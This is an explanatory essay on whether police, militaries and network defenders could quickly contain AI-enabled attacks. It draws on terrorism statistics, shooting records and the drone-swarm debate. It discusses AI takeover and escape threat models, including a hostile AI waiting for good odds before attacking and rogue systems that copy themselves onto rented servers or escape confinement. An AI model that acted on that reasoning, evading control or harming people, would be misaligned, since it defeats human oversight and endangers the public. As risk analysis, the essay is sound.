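# How quickly existing security forces could contain AI-enabled attacks, and what that means for their severity

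## The claim that early AI attacks would be contained quickly

An AI-enabled attack is a deliberate act causing serious harm in which artificial intelligence (AI) does a substantial part of the planning or execution, whether a person or the AI itself directs it. The term covers both a terrorist attack using a drone that finds its own way to a target and an AI system wrecking a hospital's network without being told to. People who study AI risk disagree about how much harm the first serious attacks would do. Much of the disagreement is about how soon police, soldiers or network engineers would stop an attack, and how much harm it would do before then.

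One view is that existing security forces would stop an early AI attack almost at once. "Early" here means the period in which AI systems still run on computers and power that others control, and do not yet command many weapons or factories. On this view, an AI that attacked people today would face armed states, depend on electricity that people supply, and lose within minutes or hours. A person attacking with AI's help would fare little better, because the police would still have more officers, more weapons and the law on their side.

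### Where the claim comes from

The claim is largely a reply to stories of sudden catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Sceptics in online debates about AI risk answer that nobody has ever succeeded at a plan of that size, and that an AI could not rehearse conquering the world. They argue that it would make mistakes, people would discover it, and it would then have to fight a conventional war alone against the rest of the planet. They add that the AI, unlike people, needs electricity to survive, and that almost all military equipment still has parts that people operate by hand.

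That reasoning is about who wins. The estimate of minutes or hours also depends on people finding the AI's hardware, or the person using it, almost immediately.

The closest statement to this claim from a group of specialists is older and more cautious. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on an Oxford workshop with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that militaries' and police forces' advantages in resources and technology "will continue" in physical attack and defence when AI augments the attacks. State security services already foil a large number of plots, they noted, and they expected AI to help with that work. They thought that detecting and responding to attacks early might be cheaper than putting up physical defences against drones everywhere.

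All of this supports the claim, but Brundage and colleagues also expected the gap between the ability to attack and the ability to defend to grow in the near term. Defences take a lot of capital, while the hardware and software for an attack are becoming easier to get. A physical attack can happen anywhere, and many people live in places that cannot afford large-scale protection. They thought some of the most worrying attacks might come from individuals and small groups with very unusual aims, who are hard to anticipate, and compared these to mass shootings by lone terrorists. The two expectations are compatible, because an army can be far stronger than one man with a drone and still arrive after he has finished. Brundage and colleagues did not estimate how long a response would take. They considered only people who misuse AI, not an AI acting on its own, and only technology that looked plausible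 within five years of 2018.

The usual argument that early AI attacks would be contained quickly is that an AI depends on human labour. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, responded to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI kills everyone, by arguing that the AI would probably kill itself too, because people run the power grid and make the chips. To be safe, it would first have to test whether it could do all that work alone, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

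This argument is about motive. It gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to hold off attacking, whereas the sceptics want to use the same dependence to stop an attack under way by cutting the supply. For quick containment, they need dependencies that somebody can cut within hours. AI Impacts put the lifetime of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI systems, at about five to seven years, so a shortage of new ones would take too long to stop an attack. AI Impacts also allowed that the reasoning does not apply to an AI without long-term goals, and that some intelligent beings do destroy themselves along with others.

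Not all military writers side with the sceptics. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. He is writing about a more capable system than the early AI attackers discussed here, so he and the sceptics could both be right.

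### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People notice the attack soon after it starts.
2. Forces able to stop the attack can reach the attacker, or can reach something the attacker depends on.
3. Those forces are stronger than the attacker, and the attacker cannot replace what it loses.
4. The attack does little harm before those forces act, and little more after they finish.

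Therefore early AI-enabled attacks do only limited harm.

The first premise is about noticing an attack, which does not require knowing who is responsible. The second sometimes does require this, because responders have to identify the right person or machines if they can stop an attack only by making an arrest or switching those machines off. Brundage and colleagues expected attribution to stay difficult without a significant effort to improve it.

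The "or" in the second premise matters because police can arrest a person who is using AI but can't arrest a program. To stop a program, responders have to target its survival dependencies, meaning the things an AI system must have to keep running, such as power, computing hardware or a network. The premise assumes an answer to the empirical question of which of these anyone can cut in practice, and how fast.

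In the third premise, "stronger" has to mean stronger at the place and time of the attack. A government's soldiers and aircraft matter only to the extent that they can get there in time. The second half of the premise, about replacing losses, is a separate condition, because an attacker that is always weaker than the defender can still outlast it by copying itself or buying new drones faster than the defender removes them.

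Only the fourth premise is about harm, and without it the other three prove very little about severity. Police might arrest a bomber ten minutes after the explosion, with no second bomb and no accomplices. The first three premises would all be true, but everyone who died would have died in the first second. The fourth premise also covers the period after the response. Committed harm is harm that has not yet occurred when responders first act but is already impossible to prevent. For example, a person may have caught a fatal, untreatable disease but not yet feel ill.

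All four premises have to be true of the same attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds in nine attacks out of ten, independently of the others. Then all four hold in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of attacks. They probably aren't independent, though, because an attacker good enough to avoid notice is likely to be good at staying out of reach as well. If failures cluster like that, all four premises hold in more than 66 per cent of attacks, but when one fails, others tend to fail too. An average over many attacks would then be a poor guide to the worst of them.

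The conclusion is also vaguer than it looks, because "limited" could mean several things. It could mean only that the attack does less harm than it would have done with no response, which hardly anyone disputes. A sceptic answering a story about human extinction needs a somewhat stronger claim, that humanity would survive. A city's emergency planners would set a far lower limit on acceptable harm. An attack that killed ten thousand people would be a disaster by their standard but still consistent with the sceptic's claim.

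Harm might also stay limited, even without a fast response, if the targets where an attack would do the most damage are protected in advance. Brundage and colleagues thought that the organisations with most to lose, such as governments and major corporations, would adopt new defences first, which would make the largest harms the least likely. Poorer states, small businesses and private individuals would remain more exposed.

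People often also infer that because early attacks would do limited harm, later ones would too. This is a separate claim and needs its own support, because it is true only if the four premises still hold as AI systems improve, or if something else takes their place. Supporters can argue that governments would learn from the first failed attacks and that defenders would also have better AI. Brundage and colleagues noted that the properties that make AI attacks easy to repeat on a large scale do the same for defences, but they also expected any balance between criminals and security forces to be short-lived as technology and policies change. Critics reply that stronger systems could hide better, spread more widely and control more of what people rely on.

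Even if security forces contained the first AI attacks quickly, they might not do the same with later ones, because the first attackers may be weaker than hostile AI systems in general. A capable and patient AI with hostile goals would have reason to wait until its chances were good. The systems that attack early would tend to be those that misjudge their chances, or those that expect developers to replace them soon and so lose little by trying at bad odds.

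### Terms

The phrase "security forces" covers police, armed forces and state cyber defenders. It leaves out private network defenders, meaning the engineers at cloud companies, security firms and attacked organisations. Unlike the state, they can often disconnect a machine they run without asking permission, but they cannot arrest anyone.

An autonomous attack is an AI-enabled attack that no human ordered. If a man tells a group of AI-guided drones to hit an electricity substation, the attack is not autonomous, however little he does afterwards. If an AI system sends the drones there in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it, the attack is autonomous, even if the system pays people to help or deceives them into it, since they are carrying out its plan. When a human ordered the attack, the police have someone to find, question and put on trial, though the drones and the damage may be the same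 in both cases.

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control and against its operators' intentions. Rogue AI and autonomous attacks overlap but are not the same. A system that copies itself onto rented servers and harms no one is rogue, but it has not carried out an attack. A border-patrol drone that selects and bombs a convoy without being told to, then obeys an order to return, has carried out an autonomous attack while still under its operators' control. Such an attack ends much faster than one by a system that ignores its operators.

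Containment means stopping an attack from doing further harm or spreading, whether or not anyone has destroyed the attacker. Neutralisation means removing the attacker's ability to resume once containment is lifted. Suppose an electricity company disconnects its control computers from every outside network, so the intruding program can no longer open any switches. The company has contained the attack. But if a copy survives on a backup drive, the attack may start again when the company reconnects, so the company has not neutralised it. When people say early AI attacks would be stopped within minutes or hours, they usually mean contained, though those who speak of an AI "losing" seem to mean neutralised.

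Computer scientists also use "containing" an AI to mean keeping it in a sealed environment so that it cannot affect the outside world. The clearer word for this is confinement. A laboratory that tests a new model on machines with no internet connection is confining it. If the model gets out anyway and begins deleting a bank's records, the engineers who cut off its access are containing an attack. Confinement happens before any attack, and good confinement is not evidence of how fast anyone could respond if it failed.

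Containment time is the time from the first hostile act to containment. It has five parts: detection, recognition, authorisation, access and suppression. In the electricity company example, with invented times, the program opens its first switch at 14:00. Alarms go off in the control room at 14:06. The engineers think they have a faulty sensor until 14:40, when they recognise an attack. A manager with the authority to disconnect the network gives permission at 15:10. Technicians reach the equipment at 15:45 and cut the last connection at 16:00. The containment time is two hours: 6 minutes for detection, 34 for recognition, 30 for authorisation, 35 for access and 15 for suppression. A break-in also counts as a hostile act, so if the program had entered the network months before opening the switch, the containment time would include those months, even though all the damage happened in one afternoon.

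Under the third premise, defenders have the larger force. This would help mainly with suppression, and perhaps with access, but suppression took only 15 of the 120 minutes in this example.

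## How response time limits harm

In the example of the electricity company, engineers contain the attack in two hours, but its severity depends on what the program did in that time. If it only opened switches, the company can close them again, and a district has lost power for an afternoon. The district may wait months for a new transformer, however, if the program wrecked a large one in the first minute. So the fourth premise, that an attack does little harm before responders act and little more after they finish, needs to be tested separately.

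### Adding up the harm

A simple formula separates the parts of the total. It is only an illustration and comes from no published model:

$$H(T) = C + \int_0^T r(t)\,dt + A(T)$$

H(T) is the total harm an attack causes if responders contain it at time T after the first hostile act. Harm could be measured in deaths, money or anything else that can be summed.

C is committed harm, which here also includes any harm the attack does in its first instant, such as when a bomb explodes. In a real attack, C can grow while responders are on their way, but it is fixed in the cases below.

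The integral is the total harm the attack does while it continues, where r(t) is the rate of harm at time t. A faster response directly reduces this part of the harm.

A(T) is the harm that continues after containment, including damage caused by the response. For example, police may shoot a bystander, or engineers may switch off a hospital's network to stop an intruder.

A(T) can offset the benefit of a faster response in the rest of the formula, because people who act at once often have to use blunt measures. Engineers who wait another ten minutes may find the one infected machine and leave the other thousand running. Waiting is worthwhile only while each extra minute prevents more damage from the response than the attack causes in that minute.

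### Three cases

Suppose the response does no damage, so that only the attack matters.

If an attack does 1 unit of harm an hour for T hours, the total harm is T units. Shootings and sieges roughly follow this pattern while they last. If responders end such an attack in half the time, they halve the harm.

If the rate instead starts at 1 unit an hour and doubles every hour, as it might for a while when software spreads from machine to machine, the total after T hours is 1.44 × (2^T − 1) units. If all the harm becomes unavoidable at the start, T makes no difference. This is true of a bomb, and nearly true of a pathogen that has infected its victims before anyone notices.

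| Containment time | Constant rate | Rate doubles every hour | 100 units committed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 91 | 100 |
| 12 hours | 12 | 5,900 | 100 |

Every row of this table fits the phrase "minutes or hours", but for the doubling attack it matters a great deal which row applies. After the first few hours, about half of the total harm has come in the most recent hour, so an hour spent finding a manager who can authorise a disconnection roughly doubles the damage.

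The same arithmetic supports the sceptics' view if responders act within minutes. After half an hour, the doubling attack has done only slightly more harm than the constant one, 0.6 units compared with 0.5. But this depends on how fast the attack grows. If the rate doubled every ten minutes, it would double twelve times before a two-hour response. Growth also stops when an attack runs out of vulnerable machines or people, and the figure of 5,900 assumes that there are enough of them for that much harm.

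### Many sites at once

The third premise is that responders are stronger than the attacker. Even if this is true at every site they reach, they can still arrive late at most of them.

Suppose attackers strike twenty sites at the same moment, and five response teams are available. Each team needs 30 minutes to contain the attack at one site, and travel takes no time. The teams contain the first five attacks after 30 minutes, and five more at each of 60, 90 and 120 minutes. Added up across all twenty sites, the attacks last 5 × (30 + 60 + 90 + 120) = 1,500 minutes. With twenty teams, the total would be 20 × 30 = 600 minutes.

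Every team succeeds within half an hour at each site, yet the attack does two and a half times as much harm as it would if every site had its own team. Doubling the number of sites to forty, with the same five teams, raises the total to 5,400 site-minutes, which is 3.6 times the harm. Real commanders would reduce the harm somewhat by sending teams to the worst sites first and calling in help from elsewhere, but travel time would increase it somewhat.

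Attacking twenty places at once used to take many people, which gave the police more chances to find an accomplice who would talk. If AI makes attacks as easy to repeat as Brundage and colleagues expected, the number of sites attacked at once may grow faster than the number of response teams.

### How deaths vary between attacks

The best records of how severity varies come from terrorist attacks. People carried out these attacks, mostly before AI could have helped them much, so the records are a guide only to how violence has unfolded under existing security forces.

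Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37,092 attacks between 1970 and 2011, counting everything a group did on one day as one attack. Nearly half killed nobody, while the 3.5 per cent that killed 21 or more people accounted for half of all deaths.

Deaths per terrorist attack follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that attacks far deadlier than the average are rare but not negligible. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) studied 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people, and the largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. They compare this to human height. If Americans' heights followed the same sort of distribution but kept their current average,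 about 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

They fitted a power law, in which the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated α at 2.38. The chance that such an attack kills at least x people therefore falls roughly as x^(−1.4), so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Their database counts each target separately, recording 11 September as three attacks, so it understates the harm from coordinated attacks like the one on twenty sites.

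Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, concluded that the September 11 attack in New York was not a statistical outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed that one, and fitted curves to the rest, resampling the data thousands of times to measure the uncertainty in their estimates. A power law fitted to attacks with at least ten deaths had an exponent (α) of 2.4 ± 0.1, and gave a 30 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 somewhere in the world over the period. Two other heavy-tailed curves that also fitted the data gave 19 and 11 per cent.

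They also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack that size between 2012 and 2021 if attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. No attack that size occurred in that period. The deadliest since 2001 was the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, with about 1,200 deaths, according to Vision of Humanity's *deadliest terror groups in 2024*. But even at the top of the forecast range, a decade without such an attack was more likely than not, so its absence is weak evidence for or against the forecast.

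Other statisticians were less sure. *The Annals of Applied Statistics* published six comments with the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, whose tail can be heavy or light, and found that the chance of an attack the size of the one on New York depended on which attacks they counted as extreme. It was 9 per cent when they used every attack with more than 10 deaths, 1 per cent with a cut-off of 50 deaths, and practically zero with a cut-off of 100. They questioned whether 853 attacks were really comparable to 11 September, and compared the exercise to using ordinary thunderstorms to predict tropical storms.

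Their own counts fit the power law well in the middle of the range. Excluding 11 September, 853 attacks killed more than 10 people and 33 killed more than 100, a 26-fold drop compared with the roughly 25-fold drop the power law predicts. The disagreement is about the range above 100 deaths, which contains only those 33 attacks.

Schoenberg (2013) suggested a different curve, which seismologists use for earthquakes. Its tail thins out faster, and it might make 11 September an outlier after all. He also doubted the method's assumption that attacks are independent, since he would expect them to come in clusters. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data with a known answer. In two of their six set-ups, the method's 90 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

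In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answered that a flexible curve can easily fit noise when there are only a handful of attacks, and that the power law was the only candidate with a published explanation of how it might arise. That is a fair defence of the power law as a starting point, but it doesn't establish how far into the most severe attacks the power law holds.

This dispute matters less to the argument about containment than it seems to. If Clauset and Woodard are right, attacks hundreds of times deadlier than the average are a normal part of terrorism. Reich and Porter's view implies that the very largest attacks come from a different process, so even a long record of police handling ordinary attacks well would be a poor guide to the largest ones.

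Cyber incidents may have an even heavier tail. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. Incidents ten times as large were only five to seven times as rare. Extrapolating from this, they expect an incident a hundred times larger than the largest in that period about once every 206 years. They estimate that it would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, which they think insurers could bear. They measured size mainly by the number of insured victims, as a stand-in for losses. One of the four largest incidents, the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, was caused by a bad software update, not an attack. The figures therefore describe how damage spreads through software that many organisations share, whether an attack or an accident starts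 it.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an estimate that biological and chemical attacks ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare. It extrapolates this relationship to attacks that kill billions, and calls this extrapolation "naive".

### Typical responses and the worst case

All these records already reflect the work of security forces. Clauset and Woodard point out that their data contain only attacks that happened, so their probabilities assume past levels of prevention and mitigation. The heavy tail remained despite the efforts of police and soldiers. It would probably have been heavier without them, but these data can't show by how much.

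Harm can easily have a heavy tail even when the typical response is good. Suppose responders have an even chance each hour of containing the attack whose rate of harm doubles every hour. Half of such attacks end within the first hour, having done less than 1.5 units of harm, but one in 1,024 lasts more than ten hours and does more than 1,470 units. Among the larger attacks, those ten times as harmful are about ten times as rare, which is a power law with α equal to 2. The average harm would be infinite if the attack never ran out of targets.

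The power law arises because harm grows exponentially over time while the number of attacks not yet stopped shrinks exponentially. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed a similar explanation for terrorism, which *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes. In their explanation, states and terrorists compete over which planned attacks are carried out, so the competition happens before an attack rather than during it.

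In the same model, if responders contain three quarters of the remaining attacks each hour instead of half, the worst one in 1,024 lasts a little over five hours and does about 45 units of harm instead of 1,470. Average harm falls to 1.4 units. This is the strongest argument for investing in a fast response, and it applies to any attack that grows. Faster containment does not reduce harm committed at the start.

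The model assumes that responders are as likely to stop an ongoing attack in its tenth hour as in its first. But an attack that has lasted nine hours is probably hard to find or hard to reach, so responders have a lower than average chance of stopping it in the next hour, and the tail is heavier than the model predicts.

Attacks may also come in bursts, so that new ones begin while the same teams are still busy with earlier ones. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, note that extreme stock-market losses cluster in time and are larger in some periods than in others, and they warn against fitting one unchanging distribution to such data. Something similar may be true of terrorism, where the toll of the worst attack varies widely from year to year. The deadliest attack killed more than 1,100 people in 2023, 237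 in 2024 and 120 in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026).

A short run of small attacks is weak evidence about the worst ones. In the data Martens and colleagues used, 3.5 per cent of attacks caused half the deaths. A random sample of twenty attacks from that data would have about an even chance of including none of these deadliest attacks.

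## Armed and drone attacks

A gunman should be the easiest attacker to contain quickly, because people hear the shots, police can drive to him, and they soon outnumber him. The United States has 25 years of records on how such attacks end. Since the attackers were people with guns, the records provide a baseline for what police can do against attacks that don't involve AI.

### How long shootings last

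The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Texas State University studied 160 "active shooter" incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2013, in which someone was killing people, or trying to, in a confined and populated place. According to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Mass Casualty Shootings* (2016), the researchers knew the duration of only 63 incidents. Of these, 44 (about 70 per cent) ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two. The share of all 160 incidents that ended within five minutes could therefore be anywhere from 28 to 88 per cent.

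Most of the attacks also ended before the police arrived, though accounts of the study differ on how many. *Research and response*, an article from Canada's federal police (RCMP), gives 60 per cent in one place and 55 per cent in another, while the Office for Victims of Crime gives at least 67 per cent. The FBI and a police training centre at the same university maintain a longer list, which contains 597 attacks from 2000 to 2024. According to figures that the City of Madison (2025) published from this list, 58 per cent ended before the police arrived.

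Slow police response is not the main reason shootings cause so many casualties. Campus Safety Magazine's *FBI Report* quotes an earlier analysis of the five attacks with the most casualties, including those at Virginia Tech and Sandy Hook Elementary School. Police reached all five in about three minutes, but the attackers had already shot many people.

In the four school shootings the FBI counted in 2024, police took an average of 1 minute 48 seconds to respond and the attacks lasted an average of 3 minutes 18 seconds, Campus Safety Magazine reported. The attackers killed 8 people and wounded 23, or about one casualty every 26 seconds. At that rate, ending each attack half a minute sooner would have prevented roughly one casualty per attack. That is well worth doing, but police who already arrive in under two minutes can't shorten their response time by much.

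### Who ends the attack

Madison's figures also give the way each of the 597 attacks ended.

| How the attack ended | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker fled | 187 | 31% |
| Police shot or overpowered the attacker | 186 | 31% |
| The attacker died by suicide | 128 | 21% |
| Civilians shot or overpowered the attacker | 80 | 13% |
| The attacker surrendered | 16 | 3% |

In 331 cases, or 55 per cent, the attacker stopped without anyone overpowering him. Police helped end some of these attacks, since in 63 of them the attacker surrendered or killed himself after officers arrived, and other attackers probably ran because they expected officers to come. But much of what looks like rapid containment depends on the attacker being a person who panics, despairs or wants to get away.

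In the 187 cases where the attacker fled, the shooting had stopped but nobody had yet neutralised the attacker.

When police do fight a gunman, they nearly always win. Between 2020 and 2024, officers exchanged fire with 52 shooters, according to the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025). Officers killed 32 and arrested 15, and the other five killed themselves. This is very strong evidence for the third premise, that responders are stronger than the attacker. But the fights are dangerous for officers. In the 2000–2013 study, attackers killed or wounded police in 21 of the 72 incidents still under way when officers arrived.

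Armed police at the scene cannot contain an attack until they act. Before the attack on Columbine High School in Colorado, the usual policy was to surround the building and wait for a specialist team. This policy lost time on access, the fourth part of containment time, even though armed police were already outside. After Columbine, police departments began training ordinary patrol officers to form a team and go in, and the RCMP article suggests that some departments should train officers to enter alone. Departments could shorten the response by changing what they instruct officers to do, without hiring anyone or buying better weapons.

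The RCMP article gives another example, the cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado. Police gathered in one car park and fire and ambulance crews in another a few hundred yards away, and the two groups communicated badly. Officers drove wounded people to hospital in their own cars, which overloaded the nearest emergency rooms. Harm from this kind of poor coordination continues after an attack is contained, and entering the cinema faster would not have prevented it.

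Locked doors protected people better than any response did. No shooter had broken through a locked door in the American attacks the researchers studied. A lock works without delay or anyone's permission, although it protects only the people behind it.

### What the shooting figures leave out

The FBI's definition excludes hostage-taking and sieges involving barricaded attackers, as well as gang, drug and domestic violence. The finding that most attacks end within minutes therefore leaves out many of the cases that could last for hours. Police may have good reasons to wait in a siege, since an assault can kill the hostages, but a record without sieges can't show how long they wait or how many people die in the meantime.

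The FBI's count is also incomplete. In *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, Riedman points out that the FBI left out the attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis, which he calls the worst school shooting of that year. He notes that political appointees ultimately decide which incidents to include. A few omissions would hardly change the share of attacks that end quickly, but omitting the worst attack in a category could substantially change the average harm.

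The share of these attacks that took place in open spaces also rose, from 9 per cent in 2000–2013 to 41 per cent in 2020–2024. In 2024 alone it was half, or twelve incidents, and in five of those the attacker moved between locations. Police arrested nine of the thirteen open-air attackers that year, six of them somewhere other than the scene. Training officers to enter a building quickly is less useful against someone who shoots from a car and drives off. So far open-air attacks have caused fewer casualties, with an average of four each in 2020–2024, compared with nine in schools and colleges.

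In the 556 incidents the FBI recorded from 2000 to 2024, attackers killed 1,432 people and wounded 2,489. That is 2.6 deaths per incident, which fits the claim of limited harm. The deadliest incident, the 2017 attack on a music festival in Las Vegas, left 58 people dead and 489 wounded, or 14 per cent of all casualties in the 25 years. The other thirty incidents of 2017 averaged about six casualties each. The Las Vegas attack and the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando, which left 49 dead and 53 wounded, together account for 17 per cent of all casualties.

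Almost all of these records are also of one person attacking alone. The 223 incidents of 2020–2024 involved 227 shooters. Every attacker in the FBI's 34 incidents for 2025 acted alone, according to Radio Big Boy's *FBI Reports 42% Rise in Active Shooter Incidents in 2025* (2026). The records are therefore weak evidence of how police would cope with dozens of attackers at once.

### The dispute over small autonomous weapons

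In 2017, people argued publicly about whether anyone could launch that many attackers without an army. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human orders, had released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, militaries build tiny explosive drones that hunt individual people, terrorists get hold of the drones, and mass killings follow around the world. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, appears at the end to argue for a ban.

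Paul Scharre thought the film was science fiction, though he accepted that swarms of killer drones in terrorists' hands would be terrible. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He is now vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The opening of his reply to the film appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017).

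He identified four assumptions in it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence against them exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he conceded that nobody could keep the basic technology from terrorists, because anyone could buy a hobby drone and the means to turn it into a crude autonomous weapon were already too common. He argued that harm would be limited because terrorists would have only small numbers of crude weapons, which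 defenders could deal with.

Russell and several co-authors answered within weeks. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (bitwrench, 2018), a blog post, reproduced long passages of their reply. They argued mainly that a few people could launch as many unsupervised weapons as they could buy, because they would no longer need a trained person to steer each one. They concluded that autonomy would shift power from states, which have treaties and trade to protect, to groups that have neither.

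They pointed out that factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, and expected mass-produced autonomous drones to cost less than an AK-47 rifle. They also noted that ISIS had an estimated budget of about $2 billion in 2015, which would buy two million drones at $1,000 each. They added that the weapons would have to be on the black market, and Scharre's third point disputes that they would be.

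They compared the problem of defence to the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They argued that few defenders have had a stronger motive to improve, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties Britain's countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, worse than at the start. This is good evidence that motivation alone doesn't produce a defence within months. It's weaker evidence about small drones, which fly lower and slower than bombers and can be stopped by a net.

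A journalist at Breaking Defense raised a different objection, that automating conventional war machines would not make them small and cheap enough for governments to hide huge swarms of them, or for terrorists to build them in a garage. Russell replied that tanks were never his main concern, since there are cheaper ways to destroy a city. He worried about what would follow once somebody had developed small autonomous weapons and set the precedent of using them.

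Both sides think that terrorists can get crude armed drones and that a defender can stop a single drone. They disagree about how many drones could arrive together, and the number affects a defence in two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that an interceptor stops a drone 95 per cent of the time, and that the defender has 500 interceptors and can fire one at each drone.

| Drones in the attack | Chance of stopping every one | Expected number that get through |
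|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 1,000 | none | 525 |

In the last row, the defender stops 475 drones but runs out of interceptors before it can fire at the other half. With unlimited interceptors, only about 50 drones would get through. The defender has to stop an explosive drone in flight, so the harm depends mostly on how many interceptors are already in place and how well they work.

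### How the predictions have held up

The war in Ukraine has shown that Russell was right about mass production. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more, according to a Reuters report that *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites. The weapons are also cheap. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* estimates that Ukraine can kill a Russian soldier with drones for around $1,000. However, Scharre doubted only that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, and most of this production has gone to armies fighting each other.

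Later work on defence by Scharre's own think tank, CNAS, supports his critics. Scharre was right that countermeasures exist, but defenders also need enough of them in the right places. CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) found that the Pentagon had invested in counter-drone defences for nearly a decade, but on too small a scale and with too little urgency. The United States still lacked enough purpose-built systems and large reserves of affordable interceptors. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* quotes the report's warning that American forces would probably struggle against large salvos and autonomous swarms without new technology, such as high-powered microwaves and AI.

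In February 2026 the same researchers, Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, wrote that recent operations in the Middle East and at the US border had exposed gaps in detection, response time and affordable interception, according to Small Wars Journal's summary, *CNAS Insights* (2026). If the US military, the best funded in the world, has trouble protecting its own forces, a city police department is unlikely to be better prepared. Neither report gives the share of drones that defenders stop, so the 95 per cent in the example above could be much too high or too low for any particular place.

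Defenders also need legal authority to bring down a drone. Small Wars Journal reported that in January 2026 the Pentagon widened the authority of US base commanders to counter drones, but that power is for soldiers protecting military sites. Police at a football match need separate authority, and they also have to consider where the drone will land.

Navies found a way to avoid this delay decades ago. Paul Scharre explained in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours that some air-defence systems have had an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down without further human approval. Because the crew authorises this before the attack, recognition and suppression can take seconds. But the system can also fire at the wrong target. Scharre mentioned that Patriot air-defence batteries hit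 friendly forces in 2003. Over a city, such mistakes would be part of the harm caused by the response.

Events so far support Scharre's view that coordinated autonomous drones would arrive slowly. In their 2018 reply, Russell and his co-authors cited a 2016 test in which three American fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a swarm. Nine years after that test, according to Scharre, tens of thousands of drones were operating on the front in Ukraine, but people still steered most of them remotely, and the drones were not really working together. He expected cooperating swarms to change warfare over the next several decades.

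Founders Pledge, which advises donors and funds work on this risk, describes faster change. It calls slaughterbots a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields and mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. It also notes that the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a drone could find its own target at the end of its flight without coordinating with other drones. Scharre was also speaking six months before the command existed. Still, early reports are weak evidence for the face-targeting drone, and Scharre's description of what most drones do seems the safer guide to 2025.

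Terrorists' access to these weapons is harder to judge. The forecasting website Metaculus ran a question on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, which closed in January 2025 with the answer no. Founders Pledge reports that the site's forecasters now give a 75 per cent chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035. Fifty deaths is about the toll of the Orlando shooting, so the forecast could come true without killings on anything like the scale shown in the film.

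### What AI changes

AI's first effect is to increase the number of attackers. In nearly all the incidents in the FBI's records, police faced one gunman, and many officers could converge on him. Enough drones would outnumber the defenders, who can then run short of interceptors and, as in the earlier example of twenty sites, response teams. The size of this advantage depends partly on whether anyone can restrict the supply of drone parts.

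Coordination could change more slowly but matter more. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because no human commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually. Software might not have this limit and could redirect thousands of drones as defenders move, whereas 10,000 drones each searching for its own target would waste much of their effort. Scharre's fourth objection to *Slaughterbots*, that terrorists can't organise large coordinated attacks, is sound as long as people have to do the organising. If software can do it, a small group would need far fewer skilled members. Defenders could use the same software to assign interceptors, but would have to buy and install it before the attack.

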